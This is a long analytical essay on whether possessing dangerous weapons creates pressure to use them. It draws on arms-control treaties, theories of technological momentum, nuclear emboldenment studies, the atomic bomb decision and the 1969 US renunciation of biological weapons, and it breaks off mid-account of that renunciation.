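# Does Merely Possessing a Dangerous Capability Create Pressure to Use It?

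## What it means to say that possession creates pressure to use

The claim that possessing a dangerous capability creates pressure to use it appears in arms control, in the history and philosophy of technology and, more recently, in arguments about AI. It concerns states, armies and companies that have built something able to do great harm, often while saying they hope never to use it. The worry is that once they have it, they may acquire new reasons to keep it, improve it and eventually use it.

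The historical record is mixed. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Germany held nerve agents for most of the Second World War and never used them on the battlefield, while Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for years in the 1980s. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union later expanded its own programme in secret. A yes or no answer is hard to give partly because "pressure to use" covers several things that can occur separately.

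Possession means having a capability that its owner could use within a short time, whether or not anyone plans to. A latent capability is an ability that exists in people, factories or a trained AI model but that nobody has yet made ready for use. For example, a country with vaccine factories and good microbiologists has a latent capability to make biological weapons, while a country with filled bombs in a bunker possesses them. Use means doing the harm, such as firing a shell, releasing germs or breaking into computers. Tests and threats do not count as use here, though either may bring it closer. Some strategists call a threat a kind of use, because deterrence (preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing) can work while the weapon stays in its bunker. But that definition would make nearly every possessor a user already, so it can't help us investigate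 whether possession leads to use.

Pressure to use is anything that results from possession and makes use more likely than the owner's original aims alone would. The definition refers to original aims because possession and use can be linked without any pressure. Possession raises the chance of use above zero simply because nobody can use a weapon they do not have. Governments that build weapons also tend to expect to fight, so if a tally of wars showed that possessors often used their weapons, that might only mean they had built them for that purpose. Evidence of pressure has to come from owners who did something their original plans do not explain.

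### Four pressures and four routes to use

The pressure to keep a capability is whatever makes it hard to give up. For example, a town would lose its factory, a general would lose a command, and a minister would have to justify the money spent on it.

The pressure to enlarge is pressure to acquire more of a capability, or better versions of it. The historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, described one source of this pressure in the maxim "Invention is the mother of necessity", meaning that an innovation usually requires further innovations before it works fully. Kay's flying shuttle, an eighteenth-century device, sped up weaving so much that the usual four spinners per weaver were no longer enough, so inventors had to speed up spinning. A new warhead similarly requires a missile to carry it, protective clothing for the crews, and detectors in case the enemy has one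 too.

The pressure to make a weapon ready leads crews to fill shells, move them forward and rehearse, which shortens the time between a decision to use the weapon and its execution. Leaders may also turn to predelegation, authorizing commanders in advance to use the weapon without a fresh order from the head of government.

In the narrow sense, pressure to use a capability directly affects the decision whether to use it. Its best-known form is use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to use a capability now because it may soon be destroyed, captured or made worthless.

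An organisation can feel some of these pressures without the others, and they can conflict. Attachment to a weapon, for example, can be a reason not to risk it. Germany built a battle fleet at enormous cost before 1914, then kept it in harbour for most of the First World War, partly because the Kaiser did not want to lose it.

A capability that someone holds can also end up being used in four ways. Its owner may decide to use it. A subordinate may use it without orders or by interpreting orders loosely. A thief or an insider may take it and use it for their own purposes. Or an accident may cause the harm without anyone choosing it. Debates about possession usually concern the owner's decision, but theft and accidents can happen even if the owner never wants to use the capability, and they become more likely the longer it is kept. Suppose, for illustration, that a store of pathogens has a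 one per cent chance each year of a theft or a leak, independent of other years. The chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent after ten years and 26 per cent after thirty. Pressure to keep a capability can therefore raise the chance of harm even if every officer involved would refuse to order its use.

### The weapons and the treaties

Biological weapons are disease organisms, such as the anthrax bacterium, spread on purpose to cause illness or death. They take effect after an incubation period of days or longer. Some diseases, such as smallpox, pass from person to person and may travel well beyond the target, though anthrax rarely spreads between people.

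Toxin weapons use poisons that living things make, such as botulinum toxin from a bacterium or ricin from the castor bean. A toxin is not alive and cannot multiply, so it harms only those exposed to it. Toxins are both biological products and chemicals, so laws on both biological and chemical weapons cover them.

Chemical weapons harm people by poisoning them. Chlorine attacks the lungs, mustard agent blisters skin and airways, and sarin disables the nervous system. Martin (2022), in *Technology, Violence, and Peace*, lists napalm alongside sarin, a looser usage than the legal one, because napalm burns people and the treaty on chemical weapons covers only toxic effects.

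Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for targets on or near a battlefield. They have included artillery shells, short-range missiles, depth charges and land mines. Strategic nuclear weapons threaten an enemy's homeland from far away. There is no agreed line between the two, and tactical weapons are not always small. Some are more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

Three treaties restrict biological, toxin and chemical weapons at different points between building and use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war, but leaves states free to develop, produce and stockpile these weapons. Many governments joined it while reserving a right to reply in kind, which gave them a lawful reason to hold stocks.

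The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, restricts possession. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, or the equipment to deliver them for hostile purposes. The restriction depends on purpose because the materials are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both harmless and harmful ends. For example, a laboratory needs live anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention did not create an inspectorate to verify that members comply.

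The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, is the most complete of the three treaties. It separately bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, as well as "any military preparations" to use them. It also requires members to destroy the weapons they have, and it created an organisation whose inspectors monitor the destruction. None of the three treaties covers nuclear weapons.

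### The argument step by step

The general case that possession leads towards use has four premises.

1. Building a capability creates people, budgets and plans that depend on it.
2. These people want it kept and improved.
3. An organisation makes plans for what it keeps, places it near the front and delegates authority over it.
4. Readiness makes use more likely in a crisis.

Each premise builds on the one before it, so someone can accept the early premises and reject the later ones. For example, a programme may be very hard to close and also very unlikely to fire anything. It helps to state what evidence would count against each premise.

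The claim that a capability creates people whose jobs depend on it is close to a truism for large programmes. It would be false if costly programmes regularly ended as easily as small ones, with staff moving on and nobody objecting. The claim is weaker for capabilities that need little upkeep. Few people's jobs may depend on a vial in a freezer, or on a skill that an AI model has shown only in a test.

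A capability's constituency is the people who depend on it and have the influence to defend it. The premise that they will defend it would fail if those closest to a weapon were indifferent to it or led the campaign to get rid of it. Officers may regard a poison weapon as a nuisance that takes up trucks and training days. Vested interests can also work against a new capability. A cavalry arm, for example, may not want tanks. Mokyr, in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, treats resistance to innovation as a central reason why new inventions fail, and traces some of it to people whose assets the new technique would put at risk. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, recounts that the inventor Elmer Sperry met the same resistance early in the twentieth century, when he seldom found a manufacturer willing to drop an established line of products for something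 new.

Evidence against the premise about planning and delegation would be a stockpile that sat in central depots for decades, with no serious war plan and with top leaders still holding the authority to use it. If such cases are common, keeping a weapon does not lead to readiness to use it, or does so only when combined with something else, such as a nearby enemy.

The last premise is the hardest to test. It implies that in crises of similar seriousness, owners with ready weapons use them more often than owners whose weapons are in storage. A believer in deterrence predicts fewer uses, since a ready weapon frightens the other side into caution. Each could be right about a different kind of use, because readiness might make a deliberate first strike less likely but an unauthorised or accidental launch more likely. Leaders also order weapons to readiness when they already expect to need them,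 so a correlation between readiness and use would not by itself show that readiness leads to use.

### The technological imperative

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Hasan Ozbekhan reversed this in the subtitle of his 1967 paper *The Triumph of Technology*, "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", to describe the habit of treating whatever is feasible as something people should do. Writers often call this the technological imperative. Ozbekhan was writing about planning, and he proposed that planners establish their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them. On this account, the imperative is a bad habit that institutions can drop.

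The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* that everything that is technique "is necessarily used as soon as it is available", and he called this the principal law of the age. By "technique" he meant every method that people have made rational and efficient, from engines to police filing systems. He thought that techniques develop by their own causes, without regard to human ends. One of his examples was the atomic bomb, whose possessor, "finding himself with so powerful an instrument, is led to use it". He quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in May 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

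As a law, the claim that possession leads to use is false. Soustelle spoke three months after France tested its first atomic bomb, and France has never used one in war. At most, the possibility of building the bomb had made it necessary, in Soustelle's sense, to have one. Ellul's wording shifts between making a thing, having it and using it, and his theory encourages this because he insists that a technique and its use are the same. He also protects the law from counterexamples. He concedes that a society may abandon a harmful technique, but only because some new technical advance has replaced it, so any abandonment counts as further proof of the law.

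Ellul's other observations are better than his law. He gives two ordinary reasons why owners hurry to apply what they have. An expensive technique has to pay off "in money, prestige, or force", and people under attack lack time, so they use the countermeasure that is available and study its effects later. He also noticed that organisations widen the uses of what they have. Police forces acquire files and surveillance methods to catch criminals, then extend them to everyone because they cannot otherwise be sure of catching criminals. A historian can check these claims about budgets, deadlines and the scope of a task in a particular programme.

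### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electric power spread between 1880 and 1930, offered a more modest theory that fits the evidence better. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he found that a large technology, once it is widely used, acquires an inertia that is hard to overcome. Engineers have learned one way of approaching problems, factories make the specialised parts, banks have tied up money in the physical plant, and professional societies and schools have formed around the technology. *Momentum*, an essay on the website of the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, adds that an organisation's early choices shape its culture, which then keeps it from exploring alternatives, while the cost of changing direction rises. In a weapons programme, this is called institutional momentum, the tendency of an organisation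 to continue and enlarge a programme because people, budgets and careers depend on it.

Hughes did not think that technology drives society, and his comparison of cities is evidence against it. Chicago had consolidated its electricity supply into a single system with a few large stations. British engineers were as capable as any, but Parliament had protected the authority of local governments, so Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview in American Heritage, describes Hughes as convinced that technology is "quite tamable". Technological systems gain momentum as they grow and age, so a young system is much easier to steer.

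Momentum also doesn't last forever. Geels points out in *Transformations of large technical systems* that most research follows these systems only until they acquire momentum. Historians who study systems that grew large will naturally find that systems resist change. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's account to later stages, when people rebuild systems, fight over them or let them decline.

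The theory is also limited when applied to weapons. A power grid continues through constant use, but a weapons programme can keep its staff employed and promoted for forty years without firing a shot in war. If anything, its staff have something to lose from a war. Momentum is therefore good support for the claims that capabilities create dependants and that dependants want them kept and improved, but it gives almost no support to the claim that anyone will use them.

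### Weapons that shape what their owners want

A more recent school tries to close this gap by arguing that weapons influence what their owners want. *Becoming weapon* (Bousquet, Grove and Shah, 2017) describes the usual view among scholars of international relations, which is that weapons are a means to an end and states acquire and use them out of rational interest. The collection of essays it belongs to rejects this view. In one of the essays, Benjamin Meiches argues that weapons have a "formative influence over human desires", and that dealing with them can make violence seem desirable as well as defensible.

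Describing weapons as agents is a way of saying that people may come to want things because they have a particular tool. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, which Hughes summarises, provides an example. The engineer Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued accuracy partly because its staff were good at improving it, while other laboratories put reliability and cost first. Strategic aims influenced how accurate missiles became, and the growing accuracy then influenced strategic aims. For instance, a plan to destroy enemy missiles in their silos becomes worth writing only when a planner has missiles accurate enough to hit them.

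This is pressure in the sense defined above, since the owner ends up with aims they did not have at the start. How strong it is remains open, because Meiches reinterprets debates about war and technology and does not measure anyone's wishes before and after they acquired a weapon. Gitte du Plessis, writing in the same collection, raises a difficulty for this view. Du Plessis contrasts the effort states have put into biological weapons with how little they have used them, and attributes the difference to the fact that armies cannot direct microbes, contain them or foresee their effects. If du Plessis is right, a weapon's properties can cancel any attraction that comes from having it.

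### Tools and intentions

The opposing view is that tools are neutral and people's intentions decide how they are used. Its best-known statement among historians is Lynn White's remark that a new invention "merely opens a door" and forces nobody to go through. Kranzberg agreed that nobody has to go in, but asked whether an open door isn't an invitation, and who decides which doors to open. He also asked whether the shape of the corridor guides people once they are inside, and whether they can turn back.

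Kranzberg nevertheless doubted the technological imperative, and gave examples. Americans spent billions of dollars on nuclear power plants and then abandoned them unfinished. The United States cut the funds for a supersonic airliner before anyone knew whether it was worth having. Rich countries banned the insecticide DDT, while India kept it because it had helped to cut malaria from 100 million cases a year to 15,000 and the alternatives cost too much. DDT is the most useful example for thinking about weapons because it was already in use, whereas the power plants and the airliner show only that people can stop before a capability exists. Of these countries, only those that could afford a substitute gave DDT up.

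The view that tools are neutral is most plausible for dual-use technology such as a fermenter, which can grow vaccine or anthrax depending on who runs it. It is much less plausible for a shell full of sarin. Martin observes that one can caress someone with the barrel of a rifle, but that people design technologies for particular purposes, which makes them easier to use for those purposes than for others. A defender of the neutral view can reply that the intention was then present from the beginning, because whoever fires the shell carries out the purpose for which someone made it, and possession has added nothing. Testing that reply would require two leaders with the same aims and the same enemy, only one of whom has had the weapon long enough to get used to it.

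## Whether having a weapon makes its owner more willing to use it

Researchers can't test this with experiments on real governments, so they compare owners with non-owners, or one owner before and after it acquired the weapon. Both comparisons have a selection problem because governments that build weapons tend to expect to fight. Owners will therefore have a higher rate of use even if ownership has no effect.

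Suppose ten states build a weapon, four to use it and six to deter. If they all act as they intended, 40 per cent of owners use the weapon and no other state does, even though possession has not changed any state's intentions. If possession leads two of the six deterrers to use the weapon as well, the rate rises to 60 per cent, and the extra 20 points are the effect of possession. Possession can also make owners less willing to use a weapon. If two of the four intended users decide against using it after watching a test, while two of the deterrers decide to use it, the rate is still 40 per cent, even though possession has changed the decisions of four of the ten states.

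The rate of use is therefore weak evidence about the effect of possession unless we also know what the owners wanted when they acquired the weapon. Better evidence would come from cases where a state built a weapon for one purpose and then used it for another, or where an owner's conduct changed soon after it armed while its leaders, enemies and budget stayed the same. States that armed for reasons unrelated to their quarrels, such as a fall in the price of weapons, would also be useful cases.

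### States that arm and states that fight

In 1993 American officials were debating whether to intervene in Bosnia. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, asked Colin Powell, the country's most senior military officer, what the point was of having "this superb military" if they could not use it. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) cites this as an example of American overconfidence after the Cold War. It also works as a counterexample to the idea that having a weapon makes its owner more willing to use it, since Powell, a career soldier, was sceptical of intervening.

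Fordham (2004), in *A Very Sharp Sword*, tested whether Albright's reasoning is typical of American decisions to use force. To account for selection, Fordham examined influence in both directions. Greater military capabilities increased how often the United States used force. Past uses of force also influenced what the country built, but there was only weak evidence that leaders could anticipate their current needs, as the selection explanation requires. That result is plausible because warships take years to build and presidents often inherit the ones they deploy.

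Fordham also found that the link between military spending and the use of force had weakened as the United States moved towards fewer, more valuable weapons and better-paid personnel. Perhaps leaders hesitate to risk forces they cannot easily replace, as the Kaiser did with the German fleet. The study is good evidence that leaders use ordinary forces partly because they are available. It is weaker evidence about nerve agents and nuclear weapons, because they suit very few crises, while a president can send ships and troops to almost any.

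*Is Happiness Really a Warm Gun?* deals with selection differently, using changes in the price of American commercial weapons that came from outside the buying countries. If a government buys more because the price fell, its earlier intentions cannot explain the violence that follows. Purchases made political repression less likely and the outbreak of civil war more likely, apparently because arms brought on wars in countries where the government would otherwise have repressed its opponents. So arms can change the course of a conflict without anyone having planned it. The result does not show that buyers became more willing to use their weapons, because a civil war also needs an opposition that decides to fight.

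### Whether nuclear weapons embolden their owners

Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and only in one war, so nobody can estimate statistically what makes their use more likely. Researchers have instead studied emboldenment, or whether a state with nuclear weapons starts more conflicts with its conventional forces. Most of them study pairs of states, called dyads, and ask whether a pair is more likely to clash when one or both members have nuclear weapons.

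*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons were more prone to low-level conflict but no more prone to war. Pairs in which both had them were not significantly less likely to fight wars, whereas previous work had implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely. A number that large usually means something is wrong with the calculation. An ordinary regression can produce estimates that approach infinity when the data include almost no wars between nuclear states.

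Bell and Miller thought that nuclear states engaged in more low-level conflict because their interests expanded after they acquired the bomb, not because they were using it as a shield while they attacked stronger neighbours. If they are right, this is pressure as defined earlier, though it leads to the use of other weapons rather than the bomb.

The finding that nuclear weapons embolden their owners has not held up well. According to *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), it depends heavily on pooling every possible pair of states in one regression. Most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about. Nuclear states tend to be large powers with old rivalries, and they would probably clash with others more often than Nepal does even without the bomb. With methods that account for these differences, the emboldening effect was no longer robust. There was robust evidence of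 deterrence, as other states were less likely to target a nuclear state in a military dispute.

States under threat are more likely both to seek nuclear weapons and to fight, so a simple comparison exaggerates the weapons' effect on conflict. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, addressed this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a state builds the bomb but have no separate influence on whether it fights. They found that nuclear weapons increased a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fought. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for status, a coefficient of 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033. The result on fighting depends on how good the instruments are, and it is hard to find anything that makes a government want a bomb but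 has no other bearing on whether it goes to war.

Nuclear weapons might also change the kind of conflict without changing the amount. Strategists have long suspected that when two nuclear states are each confident that the other will not strike first, they feel freer to fight with conventional weapons. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models this idea formally. In the model, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides fear it would turn nuclear. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's rebels. After adding a measure of it, Atwell and Logan found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict.

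Sanaei makes the more basic criticism that most of this research records only whether a state has nuclear weapons in a given year and ignores how it manages them. The studies treat a state with a few bombs in a vault the same as one with hundreds of missiles on alert, so they cannot test the premise that readiness, as opposed to mere ownership, makes use more likely.

### South Africa before and after the bomb

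Studying a single country closely avoids some of these problems. In *Nuclear Reactions*, Bell (2021) compares South Africa's conduct before and after it acquired nuclear weapons in late 1979, while it was fighting in Angola against Namibian insurgents and an Angolan government with Cuban and Soviet support. South Africa averaged 1.25 militarised disputes a year in the ten years before and 1.55 in the ten years after. From 1977 to 1979 it carried out three major operations in Angola and, apart from one paratroop raid, stayed within about 75 kilometres of the border. In the next three years it carried out fourteen, several more than 100 kilometres inside the country and one in the capital, Luanda, about 890 kilometres away.

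Bell argues that South African leaders had always wanted to go further but feared that the Soviet Union would escalate, and that the bomb gave them a fallback if it did. They planned to keep the bomb secret at first, then tell Washington about it if the war turned against them, and finally test a bomb openly. Interviews with former officials support parts of this account, though Bell notes that the officials are reluctant to say outright that the bomb made them more aggressive.

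The increase in disputes amounts to only about three more in a decade, which is weak evidence. The jump in operations is more striking, but other changes might explain it. Military spending rose from $359 million in 1970 to $2.24 billion in 1979. Bell answers that spending rose steadily, with no leap in 1979, and that South Africa had already shown in 1975 that it could fight deep inside Angola. The change of leadership is harder to discount, because the more hawkish P. W. Botha replaced the cautious John Vorster as prime minister in 1978, little more than a year before South Africa got the bomb.

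Having nuclear weapons may have affected how South Africa fought its conventional war, but the country never used them. Officials discussed using them against troops who crossed the border, but politicians never approved the idea, and the government dismantled the weapons after the threat receded.

Other new nuclear states behaved differently. Bell describes Pakistan as using its weapons to shield low-level aggression against India, and Britain as using its own to reassure allies and act more independently of the United States. Cohen disputes the British case in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Bell (2016), arguing that Bell's own evidence shows nuclear weapons led Britain to authorise aggression, at least with limited aims and over the short term.

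### The weapons effect

Psychologists can decide at random who is near a weapon, which researchers who study states cannot do. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage published an experiment in which male students received mild electric shocks, supposedly from a fellow student, and could then give shocks in return. For some of them, a shotgun and a revolver lay on a nearby table. Students who had received many shocks gave more back when the guns were there. Psychologists call this increase in aggression at the mere sight of a weapon the weapons effect.

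Fifty years of further experiments have left the effect looking less certain. Arlin Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman combined 151 estimates from 78 studies, with 7,668 participants, in a meta-analysis printed in 2018. On a simple average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, aggressive behaviour and the tendency to see others as hostile, but not anger. Some of these averages did not hold up when they checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and they concluded that the literature overestimates parts of the effect. Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* (2017) reports that the first version, published online in 2017, contained errors, which Benjamin and his colleagues corrected after another psychologist, Joseph Hilgard, asked for their data. Benjamin then urged "considerably more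 caution" about the effect on behaviour, the outcome that matters most here. *The Weapons Effect*, a later book chapter, still maintains that the effect occurs in men and women, at all ages, and even with toy weapons.

Even if the effect is real, it is very weak evidence about how states behave. The students saw the guns for a few minutes and then pressed a button that gave a harmless shock. They did not own the guns, plan with them or fire them. According to EBSCO's summary of the research, it is unclear whether laboratory results of this kind apply outside the laboratory. A president deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon usually has no weapon in sight, hears from advisers who disagree, and must consider what the enemy will do next. The effect might matter more for a frightened sentry who holds a loaded weapon and could fire it without orders.

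### A model in which weapons can pacify or inflame

These mixed results would make sense if weapons restrain some owners and provoke others. Samuel Lee, Ilari Passivirta and Alexander Zentefis model something similar in a working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026). In their model, people may attack one another and also choose how much to invest in their future. Deadlier weapons deter attacks because an attacker is more likely to die. But they also make the remaining fights more lethal, and people who expect to die young invest less, so they have less to lose.

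A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the same weapon can have opposite effects. Suppose people attack whenever the prize is worth more than their expected loss, which is the chance of dying multiplied by the value of their future. The prize is worth 10 and the chance of dying is 10 per cent. A prosperous farmer whose future is worth 80 has an expected loss of 8 and attacks. A new weapon doubles the chance of dying, which raises the farmer's expected loss to 16, so the farmer stays at home. A poor neighbour's future is worth only 40, so the weapon raises the expected loss from 4 to 8, still less than the prize. The neighbour keeps attacking and is now twice as likely to die each time. This makes saving or planting even less worthwhile, which lowers the value of the neighbour's future further.

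City Journal's *When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* (2026) explains that lethality is only one of three features of weapons in the full model. Another is offensive advantage, the ability to finish a fight before the opponent can respond, which weakens deterrence. The third is the ability to hit several targets, which helps a small group against a large one. Lee and colleagues use the model to explain why armed households in medieval Iceland kept order without a ruler and why Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns stayed peaceful despite having firearms, while guns brought escalating violence to West Africa and many Native American nations. Comanche raiders on horseback, for instance, could strike scattered Mexican settlements with little risk of retaliation. Their power grew for about a century, then collapsed because the raids had ruined the region whose wealth supported them.

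City Journal rightly says that a theory with four historical cases is not hard proof. The cases also have the selection problem. European traders in West Africa exchanged guns for slaves, so the buyers were often people who already meant to raid. The model is mainly useful for showing why having a weapon may have no single effect for a statistician to find, since an average across the farmer and the neighbour would describe neither.

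### The decision to use the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build them first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and the United States used the bomb on Japan in August. This looks like the evidence needed to address the selection problem, because the weapon was built for one purpose and used for another.

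The atomic bomb is a weaker example than it looks because the project's leaders intended to use it before they had it. According to Bell, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that the bomb could be used against Japan. Roosevelt also asked whether the project was prepared to bomb Germany, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it, said it would be. The planners preferred Japan for the first attack partly because German scientists would have learned more than Japanese scientists from a bomb that failed to explode. Fear of Germany explains why the project started, but its leaders meant the bomb for whichever enemy was still fighting. In the invented example, the United States would be among the four states that built the weapon to use it.

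Still, the project's move from test to attack suggests that it had a good deal of momentum. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president in April 1945, after the country had spent more than three years on it. According to the history website Not Even Past, there is very little documentary evidence that Truman ever actively decided to use it. Several historians have pointed to the words "Suggestions approved" and "Release when ready" in his handwritten reply to a memorandum of 30 July, but the memorandum was about a press statement, and that was what he approved for release. On this reading, Truman let a process already under way continue. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Bell quotes, found that senior officials had asked "whether it would be ready in time, not whether it should be used".

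The money spent on the atomic bomb project added to the pressure to use the weapon. The project cost about $2 billion, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that only the production of a weapon could have justified spending so much in wartime. An official who opposed using the bomb would have had to explain what the money had been for. Three days after Hiroshima, Truman said, "Having found the bomb we used it," which is how Ellul might have described the decision.

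The case that using the atomic bomb was a choice begins with the military reasons for using it. They were strong, and a president who had been given the bomb without a programme to build it would have had the same ones. Truman feared that an invasion of Japan would be as bloody as the recent battle for Okinawa. *A Momentous Rush to Judgment* (DeSantis, 1985) quotes him later explaining that the alternative was half a million casualties and saying, "I didn't hesitate a minute". American leaders were also willing to attack civilians before they had the bomb. In March 1945, 279 bombers killed about 83,600 people in Tokyo in one night with conventional bombs.

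Officials also had a chance to consider alternatives. Stimson and Groves briefed Truman at length on 25 April, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decision That Launched the Enola Gay* stresses that the decision on use belonged to the president. An advisory committee on the bomb recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning. The government went ahead even though leading atomic scientists had cautioned that a surprise attack could start an uncontrollable arms race with the Soviet Union. The historian Peter Kuznick writes that their warnings reached Truman's closest advisers, if not Truman.

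Much of the testimony on both sides comes from people who were defending what they had done. The claim that no responsible official had ever suggested holding the bomb back comes from Stimson's article of February 1947. U.S. Army (1957), an official history, calls the article the first authoritative explanation of the decision, but Wellerstein (2013) points out that it was written to answer critics. Truman's insistence that he never lost sleep over the decision deserves similar caution. The documents from 1945 are better evidence, and they show officials planning how to use the bomb more often than debating whether to use it.

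The bomb did change some American aims. Before the test, the United States expected to need Soviet help to defeat Japan. Afterwards, as Bell shows, its leaders had a new reason to hurry: they wanted Japan to surrender before Soviet forces could invade, so that they could run the occupation alone. The historian Gar Alperovitz went further and argued that Truman dropped the bomb to intimidate the Soviet Union. Most historians, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, accept Barton Bernstein's view that intimidation was a "bonus" and not the main reason. If Bernstein is right, possession probably affected the timing of the attacks more than whether they happened.

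Nagasaki is the clearer case of momentum. The air force's orders of 25 July were to drop further bombs as they became ready, so the second attack needed no new decision from Washington. The military went on to prepare a third. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped on Japan without his express permission. That single instruction stopped the process, which suggests that it had continued until then because he was content to let it.

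### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after using it on Japan in August 1945. Truman was still president, and no enemy could retaliate in kind. The advantage was temporary, and some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb of its own. If possession by itself pushed owners strongly towards use, the effect should have appeared in these years. But the United States did not use the bomb again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

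The most obvious difference from 1945 was that the war had ended. Bell describes the United States as facing no serious threat to its territory and having far more power than any rival. It used its nuclear position to take on alliances and bases around the world while sending most of its soldiers home. Having the bomb thus encouraged the United States to promise more than its shrunken army could have defended, and those promises created new situations in which a later president might have to consider using it.

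Other reasons for restraint were more practical. The stockpile was tiny at first, about a dozen bombs in 1947, and Soviet troops might have overrun western Europe in reply to an attack. So restraint during the monopoly does not prove that American leaders had come to think nuclear use wrong, although Truman's attitude had changed. When the armed forces asked in July 1948 to take custody of the bombs from the civilian commission that held them, Truman refused. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Truman said that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Yet the pressures to keep and enlarge the arsenal were at work throughout the monopoly, and by the end of 1949 the stockpile held well over a hundred bombs.

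## How a state gave up a weapon it had: the American renunciation of 1969

During the Second World War, the United States worked on biological weapons as well as the atomic bomb. The biological weapons programme began in 1942 and continued for 27 years, until President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons on 25 November 1969. No treaty obliged him to do this, and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. If institutional momentum usually keeps large programmes going, this one should have been hard to close.

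### The arsenal in 1969

By the late 1960s the US Army had two lethal microbes, the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. It had three more, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, that were meant to make people too ill to fight without killing most of them. It also had two toxins, lethal botulinum and an incapacitating poison from staphylococcus bacteria, and a fungus, wheat rust, for attacking crops. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, lists these agents in *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a popular history of the programme.

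*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a complex run by the Army Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for gas and germ warfare. Its scientists worked at Fort Detrick in Maryland and tested agents in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the agents and stored the filled munitions in refrigerated bunkers.

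The United States had few biological weapons in 1969. According to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group for the president's review of the programme, it had only eight aircraft spray tanks for biological agents and no missile ready to carry them, although engineers had designed a suitable warhead. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, about four-fifths of which went on research, development and testing. Another $5.5 million kept a pilot production plant running, and $1.5 million replaced old stock, because biological agents decay in storage. More than half of the replacement money went on wheat rust, with a yearly order of 16 tons for $800,000, according to a summary by the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. The United States therefore had a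 small biological arsenal and a much larger latent capability.

Policy on using these weapons had changed several times. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, the 1950 policy allowed gas warfare only in retaliation. From 1956 the government was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make its forces more effective, if the president agreed. The Kennedy administration withdrew that guidance in January 1963, and nobody replaced it with a comprehensive policy. By 1969 officials agreed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal germs, but they had left open first use of incapacitating ones with the president's authority.

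The 1956 change fits the premise that organisations make plans for the weapons they keep, though the Cold War had also become more dangerous since 1950. The looser policy did not lead to an attack. The council's staff thought incapacitating germs could help only in a first strike against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, such as the forces of a poor country. In the late 1960s the United States was fighting a much poorer enemy in Vietnam and had the agents in stock and the option to use them, but it did not.

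### From Laird's request to Nixon's announcement

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, explains that Laird expected criticism of the programmes, already considerable, to grow. A nerve gas test at Dugway had gone wrong in 1968 and killed about 3,000 sheep, members of Congress were proposing restrictions, and other governments were pressing for new treaties.

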